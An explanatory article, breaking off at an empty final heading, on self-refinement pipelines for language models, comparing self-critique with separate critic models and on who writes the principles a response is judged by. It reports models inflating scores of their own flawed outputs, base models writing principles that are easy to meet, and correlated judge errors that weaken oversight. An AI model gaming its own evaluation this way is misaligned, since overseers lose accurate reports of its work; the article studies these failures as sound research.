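# Separate critic models for generated principles in self-refinement

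## Base model, critic and principles

Self-refinement is a way to improve a large language model's writing. The model drafts an answer, reads a written criticism of the draft and writes a new version. In the simplest arrangement, the same model writes the criticism. A more elaborate arrangement uses two models. The *base model* first writes principles, which are standards that a good answer to the particular request should meet, and then uses them to write its answer. The *critic* scores and criticises both the principles and the answer.

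In *SPRI* (short for Situated-PRInciples), Zhan, Azmat and colleagues (2025) put a request for ideas to make pho, a Vietnamese noodle soup, spicier through such a pipeline. The final principles and final answer below are real, but the intermediate drafts are invented.

Suppose the base model drafts principles that say little more than "be helpful and respect Vietnamese cooking". The critic compares them with the request, gives them a low score and explains that they wouldn't help anyone choose between chilli oil and fresh chillies. The base model then rewrites them. The final principles recommend traditional Vietnamese chillies such as bird's eye, or foreign spices such as Korean gochugaru in moderation, and require that the heat suit the broth without overpowering it. The base model uses these principles to answer the request, and the critic scores the answer by how well it follows them.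 If the draft uses four kinds of chilli at once, the critic can cite the principle about moderation, and the base model tries again. The final answer suggests thinly sliced bird's eye or Thai chillies, a pinch of gochugaru or some Szechuan pepper, and sriracha on the side so that guests can adjust the heat themselves.

The base model is the model that writes the principles and the response and revises both. Papers also call it the actor, the generator or the policy. Zhan and colleagues also use "base" for a model that has had no training beyond pretraining on raw text, for which "pretrained-only model" is a less ambiguous name. A principle is a written standard that a response should meet, whether people fixed it in advance or a model wrote it for one request. A rubric is a set of principles written as scoring criteria. A critique is the critic's written feedback on one text, usually with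 a score, and a revision is the new version that the base model writes in response. When the base model also acts as the critic, this is called self-critique.

A principle can be hard to distinguish from an answer. Zhan and colleagues instructed the base model to keep its principles different from the response, but the pho principles already include most of the ingredients in the final answer.

Another role is the *outside judge*, a person or model that evaluates the final result but takes no part in producing it. In the dataset from which the request came, the reference answer was a single sentence listing sriracha, fresh or pickled jalapeños and chilli oil. The critic's score can't establish whether the longer answer is better, because the base model revised its text to satisfy that critic. Zhan and colleagues used GPT-4 as the outside judge in another of their tests, on replies to people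 in distress.

### From a fixed constitution to principles for one request

The loop grew out of a training method from the AI company Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without having people label harmful answers. They started with a model trained on human feedback only to be helpful, and gave it requests designed to elicit harmful replies. In one example, a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended a (fictitious) app. The researchers then gave the model a pre-written instruction to identify what was harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply, and it answered that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be a crime. They gave it another instruction to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, and the new version advised against the hacking and warned of legal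 trouble.

Each principle was a pair of instructions, one for criticising and one for rewriting. The researchers wrote sixteen principles, in what they described as a fairly ad hoc way, and called the collection a constitution. The pipeline put each of about 183,000 requests through four rounds, and in each round it drew one principle at random, regardless of the request's topic.

The first revision usually removed most of the harm. Over further rounds, a scoring model trained on human judgements rated the answers increasingly harmless but also less and less helpful. Adding principles to the constitution did not significantly affect the harmlessness scores, although Bai and colleagues expected it to make the answers more varied. There was some doubt from the start about how much the critiques helped. In samples from the largest model, they were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or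 overstated, yet the revisions were still generally more harmless. When models rewrote their answers without a critique, small ones did worse, but the difference was barely visible for large ones. The researchers kept the critiques partly because they make the process easier to inspect.

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) dropped both the constitution and the training. They used one model with three prompts. The model writes a draft *y*₀ from a request *x*, then feedback *f*₀ from *x* and the draft, then a new version from *x* and all the previous drafts and feedback. It repeats the feedback and revision steps until the feedback contains a stop signal or the loop reaches a limit, which was four rounds in their tests. Worked examples in the prompt teach the model to identify a specific fault and propose a specific remedy in its feedback.

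Gains were very large on some of the seven tasks Madaan and colleagues tested. GPT-4's refined dialogue replies won 74.6 per cent of head-to-head comparisons, against 25.4 per cent for its first drafts. Its maths results barely improved, from 92.9 to 93.1 per cent of problems solved. Madaan and colleagues traced this to the feedback step. In 94 per cent of the maths cases, the feedback from ChatGPT, which they also tested, was that everything looked good, so there was nothing to revise. Results also depended on how specific the feedback was. On a task of reversing a text's sentiment, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with no feedback.

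Self-Refine had no written principles, but a model without them still judges by some standard. *Reflect* (2026) compared Self-Refine with its own method, which uses a fixed constitution for critique and revision. It reports that unmodified Self-Refine sometimes gave feedback that didn't match the constitution. The model seemed to fall back on standards such as helpfulness and harmlessness, probably from its earlier training. To make the comparison fair, the researchers had to rewrite the Self-Refine prompts to refer to the constitution.

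Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues (2023) introduced a separate critic in *REFINER*. They trained a small model to find faults in the intermediate steps of answers to reasoning problems. To create training data, they took correct steps, damaged them automatically (swapping a plus for a minus, say) and labelled each damaged copy with the type of error. The critic produces remarks such as "the operator in #0 is incorrect", which the base model uses to try again. On one set of maths word problems, GPT-3.5 solved 67.1 per cent unaided, 67.6 with Self-Refine and 70.6 with the trained critic. The gain is modest, but the critic had 220 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) against GPT-3.5's 175 billion.

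Paul and colleagues also compared the two models as critics, on 500 cases per task. The small critic gave exactly the right feedback for 69.5 per cent of the maths cases, and GPT-3.5 for 63.5 per cent. On artificial logic problems, the figures were 95.5 and 34.5 per cent. The test favours the small critic somewhat, since it had trained on feedback in that format while GPT-3.5 saw only a couple of examples per error type. Each small critic handles only one task, however, and can name only the types of error that people listed for it beforehand.

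One of the REFINER tasks looks like a small, early version of generated principles. The base model took a situation, a person's intention and an immoral action as input, wrote a relevant moral norm, and then wrote a moral action consistent with that norm. The critic gave feedback on the norm. Human judges found 69 of 100 norms relevant to the story, compared with 49 from a model without a critic. But the judges agreed only weakly with each other about norms, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

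SPRI, from the University of Texas at Austin and IBM Research, combined generated principles with a separate critic in 2025. The base model writes principles for every request, and the critic, a model built specifically for giving feedback, judges first the principles and then the response. The critic need not be larger or stronger than the base model. People can still supply a few *seed examples*, sample requests each paired with a principle, which the base model sees before it writes its principles.

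### What goes wrong with fixed principles

Zhan and colleagues generate new principles every time because, they argue, what counts as harmful or unethical often depends on the situation. They raise this objection to the Constitutional AI instruction to look for anything "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal" in a reply.

One of the paper's examples is an online post by a student who has sat two of seven A-level exams, the British exams that decide university places, and has three more in the next three days. The student describes losing hair in the shower, a clenched jaw and no appetite. A critic given the instruction above might accept a reply that told the student to stop complaining and study harder, because it would break no law and contain no slur. That reply would still be bad, and quite possibly harmful, but recognizing why requires some idea of what the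 student needs to hear. With the critic's help, GPT-4o-mini wrote principles for the post about separating self-worth from grades, acknowledging the anxiety without assigning blame, and gently suggesting healthier ways of coping.

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai et al., 2023) tested a constitution with a single principle, roughly that the assistant should do what is good for humanity. The largest dialogue models generalised from it to harmless behaviour and expressed no interest in things like gaining power, though the principle didn't mention them. More detailed constitutions still gave finer control over particular harms. The result suggests that larger models are better at filling in a vague principle. If so, the case for detailed principles weakens as models improve, at least for ordinary requests.

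*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) draws on the same experiments to argue that a model supplies the meaning of "good for humanity" from its training data, and so may lean towards the perspectives that are common there, in a way that is hard to detect before deployment. A base model that generates the principle "acknowledge feelings without blame" draws on the same training data it would have used to interpret "harmful". But it writes the principle before the answer, so a critic or a person can read its interpretation and object.

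### Two uses of the loop

The loop can improve one answer or produce training data. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of written feedback for language models, classifies feedback by whether its effect lasts. Feedback at answering time changes a single output but not the model, while feedback at training time changes the model and so all its later outputs.

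In the first use, the user waits while the models draft, criticise and revise. Every round requires further model calls, so needless revision wastes time and computation. To avoid this, a prompt in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) has an evaluator first decide whether to keep or revise a response, and keep it if the remaining faults are too slight to matter.

In the second use, developers run the loop over thousands of stored requests, with no user waiting for a response, and use the results for *fine-tuning*, which is further training of an existing model. The fine-tuned model can be different from the one that wrote the responses. Zhan and colleagues had a large model write the responses and then trained several smaller ones on them.

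There are three main ways to train on what the loop produces:

- In *supervised fine-tuning* the model sees requests paired with good answers, and training makes those answers more probable. The loop supplies the revised answers. Bai and colleagues did this with the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that the new model would stay useful.
- *Preference training* uses two answers to the same request, one better and one worse, and pushes the model towards the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method that learns straight from such pairs. A draft and its revision can form a pair, provided the revision really is an improvement.
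- In *reinforcement learning* the model writes new answers during training, something scores them, and training favours whatever scores well. Constitutional AI's later stage worked this way. A separate feedback model chose the better of two answers according to a principle, its choices trained a scoring model (a "preference model"), and the assistant then trained against those scores.

Supervised training data usually omits the critique. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), a critic prompt applies one principle to an answer and returns a rationale with a short list of required changes. A reviser then rewrites the answer using only that critique, and a model from the Mistral family trains on the original request and the revised answer. Because the reviser's prompt leaves out the principle, a fault that the critic misses will probably survive into the training data. The model trains without the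 principle or the critique, so it has to learn the standard from the answers alone. SPRI's training data also pairs requests with final responses and leaves out the principles.

A bad critique therefore does more harm in training than at answering time, when it spoils only one reply. A model trained on the feedback can learn its quirks and repeat them. When Bai and colleagues ran their reinforcement learning for too long, the assistant became overly harsh with some users and told others that they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts.

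## Deciding whether the critic should be a separate model

Self-critique costs less than a separate critic because a team runs only one model, needs no data for training a critic, and can change how the critic works by editing a prompt. The usual arguments for spending more on a separate critic rest on suspected weaknesses of self-critique. A model that lacked some knowledge while answering still lacks it while checking, so it may miss its own mistakes. It may also score its own writing too generously, or simply be a worse judge than a model trained for judging.

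"Separate" can mean several things, and they don't address the same weaknesses:

- A *separate call* runs the same model again in a fresh context. The model sees the request and the draft, but not the reasoning that led to the draft. Its knowledge and habits stay the same.
- A *separately trained copy* starts out as the same model, and developers then train it to write critiques. It may judge better, but gaps left by pretraining probably remain.
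- A *model from another family* had different pretraining. (A family is a set of related models, usually in several sizes, such as Llama 3 or Qwen3.) It can know things the base model doesn't, but this helps only if the two models really do make different mistakes.

### Finding its own mistakes

Some early successes of self-correction depended on access to the correct answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that two earlier studies used those answers to decide when to stop. If the model's first answer was right, the loop ended, so a bad critique could never spoil it. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9 to 84.3 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 75.8 to 89.7 per cent on a multiple-choice test of common sense.

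Huang and colleagues then removed the correct answers, so the model had to review its own answer and decide whether to change it. After two rounds, GPT-3.5 fell to 74.7 per cent on the maths and 41.8 on common sense. GPT-4 fell from 95.5 to 89.0 on a sample of the maths problems, and Llama 2 from 62.0 to 36.5. The researchers tried three wordings of the review prompt on Llama 2 and a newer GPT-4, and none of them raised accuracy.

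The models could revise their answers but couldn't identify which ones needed revision. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the maths problems, and when it did change one, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake.

Another experiment by Huang and colleagues matters more for a pipeline with principles. They reran a Self-Refine task in which the model must fit a long list of given concepts into one text. With the original prompts, refinement raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the initial prompt did. When they put the fuller instructions into the initial prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8, and refinement lowered that to 75.1. In SPRI, the base model is given the principles before it drafts the response, so it already has the fuller instructions. A critique then has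 to find where the draft departs from the principles, which is harder than restating them.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) came to a similar view after surveying research up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They found no reliable evidence that a model can improve its answers on general tasks when it is only prompted to critique them. The exceptions were tasks that suit self-correction unusually well, such as questions whose answer is a list that the model can check item by item. Self-correction worked with reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running code, or with a lot of training data. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was writing the feedback.

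These results come from models that are now old. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six somewhat newer ones on eight sets of maths and multiple-choice questions. Each model criticised an answer and rewrote it, and the score for its critiques was the share of rewritten answers that were correct. When the models criticised and rewrote their own answers, five of the six scored lower than they had originally, by 1.8 to 5.1 percentage points on average. The exception was o1-mini, an early reasoning model (one trained to reason at length before answering), which gained 3.3 points.

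Even that gain looks unreliable. On a set of college maths questions, o1-mini gained 24 points, but its direct score was only 20.1 per cent, about half what the other models scored. Self-critique may have fixed a problem specific to its first attempts. On a set of science and engineering questions, self-critique lowered o1-mini's score by 28 points.

Tang and colleagues also ran a "cross-critique" test, in which each model criticised and rewrote other models' answers. Average scores were 5.1 to 15.6 points above the starting level, but this doesn't quite show that separate critics are better. The researchers had chosen the answers so that half were wrong, which set the starting level at 50 per cent and left plenty to correct. By contrast, Qwen2.5-72B started at 96.7 per cent on its own GSM8K answers. The critic also did the rewriting, whereas in a pipeline like SPRI the base model has to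 use another model's critique.

In the same results, four of the six models scored lower when they repaired other models' answers than when they answered the questions themselves. GPT-4o scored 58.6 per cent answering directly and 55.1 per cent repairing. The inputs were deliberately tricky, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. Still, a team whose critic is stronger than its base model should check whether the critic would do better answering directly.

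### Favouring its own text

Principles for comforting an anxious student can't be checked against an answer key the way a maths answer can, so the refinement loop depends on the critic's score. A critic that overrates the text will stop the loop too early or accept changes that don't help.

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured self-bias in six models, defining it as the average difference between the score a model gives its own output and the output's true quality. Their main task was translation into English from languages such as Yoruba and Igbo. The scoring scheme took off one point for a minor error and five for a major one, with a minimum score of −25. Each model translated a sentence, then criticised and rewrote the translation for up to ten rounds. The loop kept a rewrite only if the model scored it higher than the current translation.

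The correct translation of one sentence described four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4's first attempt described four rats without diabetes that had developed it. A human rater and GPT-4 both scored this −11. After two rewrites, GPT-4 had called the rats "non-diabetic" and written that the speaker "elaborated" instead of "added", but the meaning was still backwards. The human score stayed at −11, while GPT-4 raised its own score to 0, a perfect mark.

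Across the sample, GPT-4's self-bias on Yoruba rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points over ten rounds and Gemini's rose from 9.6 to 17.6, while human ratings showed no measurable improvement in the translations. Those figures rest on one graduate student's ratings of 50 examples, but the larger experiments, which used an automatic measure of closeness to a reference translation, had similar results. An automatic measure of fluency did rise with each round, so the loop improved fluency but did not produce the gains in quality that the models' own scores indicated.

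Xu and colleagues also tested whether models give higher scores to text in a familiar style. They had each model paraphrase 100 translations from an unrelated system. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the original translations. Their paraphrases were worse than the originals, but both models scored them higher.

A fresh context doesn't seem to remove the bias. Each call in the refinement loop received only the latest translation or feedback, and the bias still grew. Xu and colleagues didn't compare this with a loop that kept the full history, so a fresh context may still help a little.

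Size helped somewhat. The largest Llama 2 model's bias levelled off after the fifth round, while the bias of the two smaller models kept getting worse.

Teams that make training data face a further problem if they choose the best of several drafts by the model's own score. When Xu and colleagues raised the number of drafts from 1 to 32, the self-bias of Llama 2 7B rose from 8.8 to 20.9. With more drafts, the model is more likely to badly overrate one, which then gets the highest score and is chosen. Training on these overrated drafts would teach the model to write more like them.

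Accurate outside feedback did improve the translations. The human score for GPT-4's sentence about the mice rose from −11 to −2 and then −1. But the outside critic, a model called InstructScore, had access to the correct translation. It gave GPT-4 the location and severity of the errors, but not the corrections. The experiment shows that a base model can use an accurate critique to improve its work, but it does not show whether a separate critic can produce one without seeing the answer.

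### Training for the job

REFINER offers some direct evidence, since its small trained critic helped GPT-3.5 a little more on maths word problems than self-critique did. Tayal and colleagues take this result as a sign that feedback quality is the main bottleneck. The result doesn't show why the feedback was better, though, because the critic both came from a different model family than GPT-3.5 and had been trained for the task.

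Kamoi and colleagues list similar cases in which small trained models correct a large one, as well as cases in which a single model fills both roles. Researchers trained InstructGPT on human assessments to criticise its own summaries, and others trained Llama models on feedback from ChatGPT. So poor judging isn't by itself a reason to add a second model, because training can teach the base model to judge. A team that worries the extra training will spoil the model's writing can train a copy instead.

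Such training probably can't fill gaps in knowledge. If the base model rates a harmful remedy as safe, learning the form of a good critique won't correct that error. Some of the fault-finding examples might cover it, but nobody can write examples for every gap.

### Whether another family makes different mistakes

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) made the broadest comparison, testing 37 models on nine benchmarks, from Sudoku to social science questions. One model, the solver, answered a question. A verifier then received the question and the answer, reasoned about them and marked the answer correct or incorrect. The verifier could be the same model, another model from the solver's family, or a model from a different family.

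The measure was *verifier gain*:

gain = precision − solver accuracy

A verifier's precision is the share of the answers it accepts that are right. If a solver is right 60 per cent of the time and the verifier's precision is 75 per cent, the gain is 15 points, which is how much accuracy would rise if the solver kept producing answers until the verifier accepted one. Lu and colleagues checked this measure by running that procedure with up to ten attempts, and the predicted gains matched the real ones well.

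Gains from verification were smallest when models checked their own answers, slightly larger when they checked answers from other models in the same family, and largest across families. Gains also shrank as the solver's and verifier's answers became more similar. Stronger models gained no more from self-verification than weaker ones. Better solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

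Part of the explanation may be that recent reasoning models already check their work while answering, so a second check by the same model adds little. Lu and colleagues searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96 per cent of Qwen3's answers and 73 per cent of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2 per cent for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

This is the best evidence for a critic from another family, but the verifiers gave only verdicts, not written critiques, so the experiment doesn't show whether another family's advice is easier to act on. Lu and colleagues also counted a pretrained-only model and its further-trained version as two families, so some of the "cross-family" pairs may share their pretraining.

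A different name on the model doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of how far two models' answers coincide beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance matters because two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions even if their errors are independent. A κ of 0 means that the models agree no more than they would if their errors were independent, and a higher κ means that their mistakes overlap more. Two different wrong answers to the same question count as disagreement.

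Goel and colleagues then had nine judge models mark 39 models' answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Some of the higher marks were deserved, since accurate models tend to resemble one another. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, similarity and marks still had a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen2.5 judge marked 71 per cent of a much smaller Qwen2.5 model's answers as correct, but only 67 per cent of a large Llama model's. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the smaller Qwen2.5 model scored 41.

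The similarity effect also held between models from different families, so buying a critic from another company isn't enough to avoid it. In training, Goel and colleagues found that a strong model learning from a weaker model's labels improved more on tasks where the two differed more. A critic therefore doesn't need to be better than the base model overall, as long as it gets different things right.

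*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models from one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same developer (by about 7 percentage points) or had the same architecture (by about 8). In one extreme case, a text-only Llama model and a larger Llama model that also handles images, probably built on a close relative of the first, agreed 97 per cent of the time when both were wrong. A good deal of further training had evidently left the errors in place, so a critic trained separately from a copy of the generator may still share the generator's errors.

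Accurate models also shared more errors than weak ones did, and Goel and colleagues report the same trend. For some questions, changing the critic won't help. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions, and all of them got the same 160 wrong. Each question had nine wrong options, yet all 37 models chose the same wrong option on one of the 160, and 36 models did so on six others. Some of these apparent errors may be faults in the answer key, but no critic from that group would have caught the rest.

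### The case for one model

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) got good results from a single model on competition maths. The model writes eight independent solutions to a problem, then takes each through four rounds of continuing the reasoning, criticising it and correcting it. A majority vote among the eight final answers decides the result. Voting offers some protection against the problem that Huang and colleagues found, because one solution spoiled by a bad critique can't outvote the other seven.

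A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 29.4 per cent on the MATH500 benchmark by voting over eight solutions, and 58.0 per cent with the full method. When Bilal and colleagues removed the critique, so that the model corrected each solution without written feedback, it scored 55.6 per cent. Nearly all the improvement came from continuing and rewriting, and the critique added 2.4 points. The critique added 5 points on another benchmark, AMC, and 1.2 to 2.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter model on the larger sets. It never lowered the score. Some of these differences represent very few problems. On the AIME competition problems, a gain of 6.67 points is two problems out of thirty.

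With eight solutions, four rounds and three steps per round, the method makes 104 model calls, while the plain vote makes eight. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't give the plain vote the same amount of computation. Matching the computation can matter. When Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers, the debate scored 83.0 per cent on GSM8K with nine responses in total, while a simple vote among nine responses scored 88.2 per cent. Voting doesn't work for principles and open-ended replies, though, because no two drafts will match.

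*STaPLe* (Self-Taught Principle Learning) is closer to the subject. In *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2025) aimed to have models of 7 to 8 billion parameters find their own principles without help from a stronger model. They used expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method that alternates between estimating a hidden quantity and adjusting the model to fit the estimate. Here the hidden quantity is the principle that would turn a draft into a better answer.

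Each training request *x* comes with a target response *t*, a good answer that already exists in a public dataset. The model writes a draft *y*₁, and the aim is to find a principle *z* and a revision *y*₂ that bring it closer to the target. Formally, training increases

*p*(*t* | *x*, *y*₁) = Σ *p*(*t* | *x*, *y*₁, *z*, *y*₂) · *p*(*z*, *y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁)

where the sum runs over all possible principles and revisions. The second factor is the model in training, which proposes principles and revisions. The first is a fixed measure of how well a revision matches the target. Nobody can compute the whole sum, so the loop works with samples:

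1. The model drafts a response. If the draft is already close to the target, the loop accepts it as it stands.
2. Otherwise the model sees the target as a hint and proposes several principles for improving the draft.
3. It criticises the draft by each principle and writes a revision. It can't see the target at this point, which makes simple copying harder.
4. The loop keeps the revision that is closest to the target, provided it's closer than the draft was. If no revision is closer, the loop throws the example away.
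5. The model trains on the surviving examples, each consisting of the request, draft, principle and revision. The critiques aren't included.

Steps 1 to 4 are the expectation step and step 5 is the maximisation step. The improved model then repeats the process on new requests. Ramji and colleagues used 50,000 requests in the first pass and 10,000 in each of the next three.

The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the result and several alternatives won on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers with those of a reference model. "Revisions only" is the same loop, but the model trains on the chosen revisions without the principles.

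| Model | Before | Self-Refine | Trained on targets | Revisions only | STaPLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.9 | 26.1 | 26.4 | 31.8 | 33.4 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 30.2 | 31.7 | 30.1 | 35.6 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.4 | 30.7 | 30.0 | 37.8 | 40.2 |

Self-Refine, which relies only on the model's own feedback, barely changes the scores. Training directly on the target responses doesn't help either. Training the model on its own revisions, after using the target responses to filter out the bad ones, raises scores by 5 to 7 points. Training it to state the principle first adds another 2 or 3.

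Although STaPLe has no second model, it does have an outside signal. The model writes the critiques, but STaPLe selects revisions by comparing them with target responses, and selection is the part of the critic's job that self-critique does badly. The comparison measures overlap in wording (Rouge-L), so a revision that makes the same point in other words may be rejected. A principle written with the target in view can also include part of the answer, which Ramji and colleagues admit, though they think the prompt discourages it. The main limitation is that someone must already have good responses to similar requests, although the model needs no targets after training.

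### When each arrangement is worth its cost

A separate call to the same model takes one prompt and some computation, so it's the natural version to build first. It's likely to be enough when something other than the model's opinion decides whether to accept a revision, such as a test that the code must pass or a target response. If the loop stops after a round or two, it's also defensible for answering live requests, where a bad critique spoils only one reply. Even then, the team should try the loop without the critique. Bilal and colleagues' small model got most of its improvement that way, and Bai and colleagues found with Constitutional AI that large models revised almost as well without critiques.

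Training a copy, or training the base model itself for both roles, makes sense when the model has the knowledge to criticise a draft but doesn't use it. A rough test is to give the model drafts with known faults, first without mentioning the fault and then naming it in the prompt. Training on critiques might help if the model can explain and fix the fault once it's named but never mentions it unprompted, and probably won't if the model defends the draft even then. Training requires a large set of good critiques, and a separate copy also needs a second set of weights to be stored and run. This is easiest to justify for a narrow task that comes up thousands of times, like REFINER's maths problems.

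A critic from another model family is most valuable when the loop produces training data for open-ended requests. These requests have no answer key for checking whether the critic overrated a draft, and the trained model will repeat any flaws the critic misses. The cost also matters less, because the critic runs only while the team builds the dataset. SPRI was designed for this situation, and I expect self-critique to do the most damage here, although the direct evidence comes mostly from translation and maths.

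The team can check its choice of model family by collecting a few hundred of the base model's drafts, having people mark the faults, and counting how many of the faults missed by self-critique each candidate critic finds. A candidate that scores well overall but misses the same faults as the base model adds cost with little benefit, and the most capable candidate may share the most errors with the base model. If the best candidate is also much stronger than the base model, the team should have it write some of the answers itself for comparison, since its critiques may just be a roundabout way of getting its answers.

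## Deciding who writes the principles

In SPRI, the critic can return the principles for revision, but the model being judged still writes them. Other teams have used a different model to write the principles.

*IterAlign* (Chen, Wen et al., 2024) had GPT-4 read a weaker model's bad answers and write principles to prevent such answers. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) introduced Self-Principled Critique Tuning, which trains a judge to write its own principles before each judgment. The other three papers use a separate step to write rubrics. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu et al., 2026) trained a rubric generator alongside a judge, and *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo et al., 2026) paired its generator with a second model that also rewrites the answer. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh et al., 2026) tested an ordinary model's rubrics on sample answers instead of training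 a generator.

| Method | Who writes the standard | Who judges | Who revises |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPRI | Base model, with feedback from the critic | Separate critic | Base model |
| IterAlign | GPT-4, from the base model's bad answers | GPT-3.5 finds the bad answers, then the base model checks its own | Base model |
| Self-Principled Critique Tuning | The judge | The same judge | Nobody |
| OpenRubrics | Trained rubric generator | Separately trained judge | Nobody |
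| CriticGen | Trained rubric generator | Second trained model | The second model |
| Rubricon | Any general model, plus tests on sample answers | A verifier model, one criterion at a time | Nobody |

Methods that don't revise answers produce scores or verdicts, which developers use to rank answers or as the reward in reinforcement learning. A pipeline that does revise answers can still write and test its principles the same way.

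### When the base model sets its own standard

It is convenient to have the base model write the principles because it is already running. SPRI needs neither a stronger model nor a bad answer to start from, which Zhan and colleagues count as an advantage over IterAlign. But a model that writes its own standard can write one that is easy to meet.

Even without intending to, a model tends to write principles that describe what it would have done anyway, so whatever it overlooks will be missing from both the principles and the answer. In one of SPRI's published examples, a person describes constant sadness after a year of isolation and mentions a therapist they rarely see because they can't afford more sessions. Llama 3.1 70B, with the critic's help, wrote principles about validating the person's feelings and encouraging them to seek more support, "such as a new therapist or support groups".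 The reply suggested exactly that. Neither the principles nor the reply mentions money. The critic's chance to catch this omission was when it checked the principles, because in the second stage it scores only how closely the reply follows them, and this reply follows them well.

So the first check has to catch principles that are too easy to meet. In SPRI, the critic scores the principles from 1 to 5 on how useful they are for guiding the response, and a 4 is enough to pass. The scoring guide gives a 2 to principles that are vague or lack depth, which should stop the emptiest ones. But it has no criterion for whether a poor answer could meet the principles, and a principle can be clear, relevant and almost impossible to fail. For a 5, the principles must also apply broadly to similar questions. That pulls the base model away from the details of the request, which were the reason for writing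 new principles.

Another of SPRI's example requests is "What is it like to live in Arizona?" Here are two invented principles for it:

- *Vague:* Give a fair and respectful picture of life in the state.
- *Checkable:* Name at least two drawbacks of daily life there, and say which part of the state each one affects.

A critic could reasonably call the vague principle useful, even though almost any polite answer meets it. The dataset's reference answer praises the sunshine, the golf courses and the friendly people, and mentions no drawbacks. A critic would struggle to mark it down for unfairness, but it plainly fails the checkable principle.

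SPRI's actual principles for this request are somewhere in between. They require an answer to cover both positive and negative aspects, which the reference answer would fail, but they also call for avoiding stereotypes and highlighting the state's diversity, which most answers would pass. SPRI's final answer says that the desert and the summers "can be unforgiving", and the rest describes attractions. Read literally, that covers both sides, but it fails the checkable principle because it doesn't say where in Arizona the summers are hard to bear.

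A checkable principle isn't necessarily a good one. You can easily check whether an answer follows the principle "Mention the Grand Canyon", but you learn almost nothing about the answer's quality by doing so.

A team can reduce the conflict without changing who writes the principles. The critic's first prompt could ask it to try writing a poor answer that meets every principle, and to send the principles back if it succeeds. In the second stage, the critic could also score how well the reply serves the request itself, which would let it bring up the cost of therapy. Zhan and colleagues don't report testing either change.

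The conflict gets worse if a team trains the base model on the critic's second-stage scores, because the model can then raise its scores by writing easier principles. SPRI avoids this by fine-tuning only on the final responses.

### A stronger model that writes from failures

IterAlign uses GPT-4, rather than the base model, to write the principles. The base model first answers red-teaming prompts, which are designed to provoke harmful answers. GPT-3.5 marks each answer as positive or negative, and GPT-4 identifies what the negative ones have in common and writes principles to address it. The base model then checks its own answer against each principle in random order, revises it where necessary, and trains on the result. The improved model gets the next batch of prompts, so the new principles should target the remaining problems.

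Chen and colleagues tested IterAlign on six models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions about harmlessness, the smaller Vicuna model's score rose from 79.3 to 93.1 per cent, a difference of only seven or eight questions, and the larger one's rose from 79.3 to 81.0. The larger model improved more on written answers to questions that test truthfulness, with human raters finding 29 per cent satisfactory before IterAlign and 44 per cent after. Chen and colleagues ran each training experiment only once.

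They also claim that IterAlign improved Llama 2 7B more than Meta's own training on over a million human annotations did. That claim depends on an overall score of 81.4 per cent, which looks like an error. The four category scores behind it are 65.5, 69.5, 63.9 and 81.4, so the overall score must be below 81.4.

The principles vary in quality. The first one for the smaller Vicuna was not to support "any harmful, unethical, or illegal actions", which is about as general as the fixed instruction that Zhan and colleagues objected to in Constitutional AI. Some later ones were more specific, such as double-checking calculations. One entry for the larger Vicuna is a comment rather than a principle. GPT-4 had described a message as "neutral as it is an internal thought", and the pipeline stored that description with the principles.

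The principles therefore still need checking even when a stronger model writes them, and IterAlign has no step for this. It does have GPT-3.5 recheck the revised answers, and GPT-3.5 found no bad ones left. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the base models' ability to follow principles in a prompt, but a lenient grader would have produced the same result.

Chen and colleagues expect the stronger model's safety to limit that of the trained model. The method also can't produce a principle until after a failure. It suits a team that has a record of its base model's failures and wants standing rules to prevent them, but it is less useful for new kinds of requests.

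### A judge that writes its own principles

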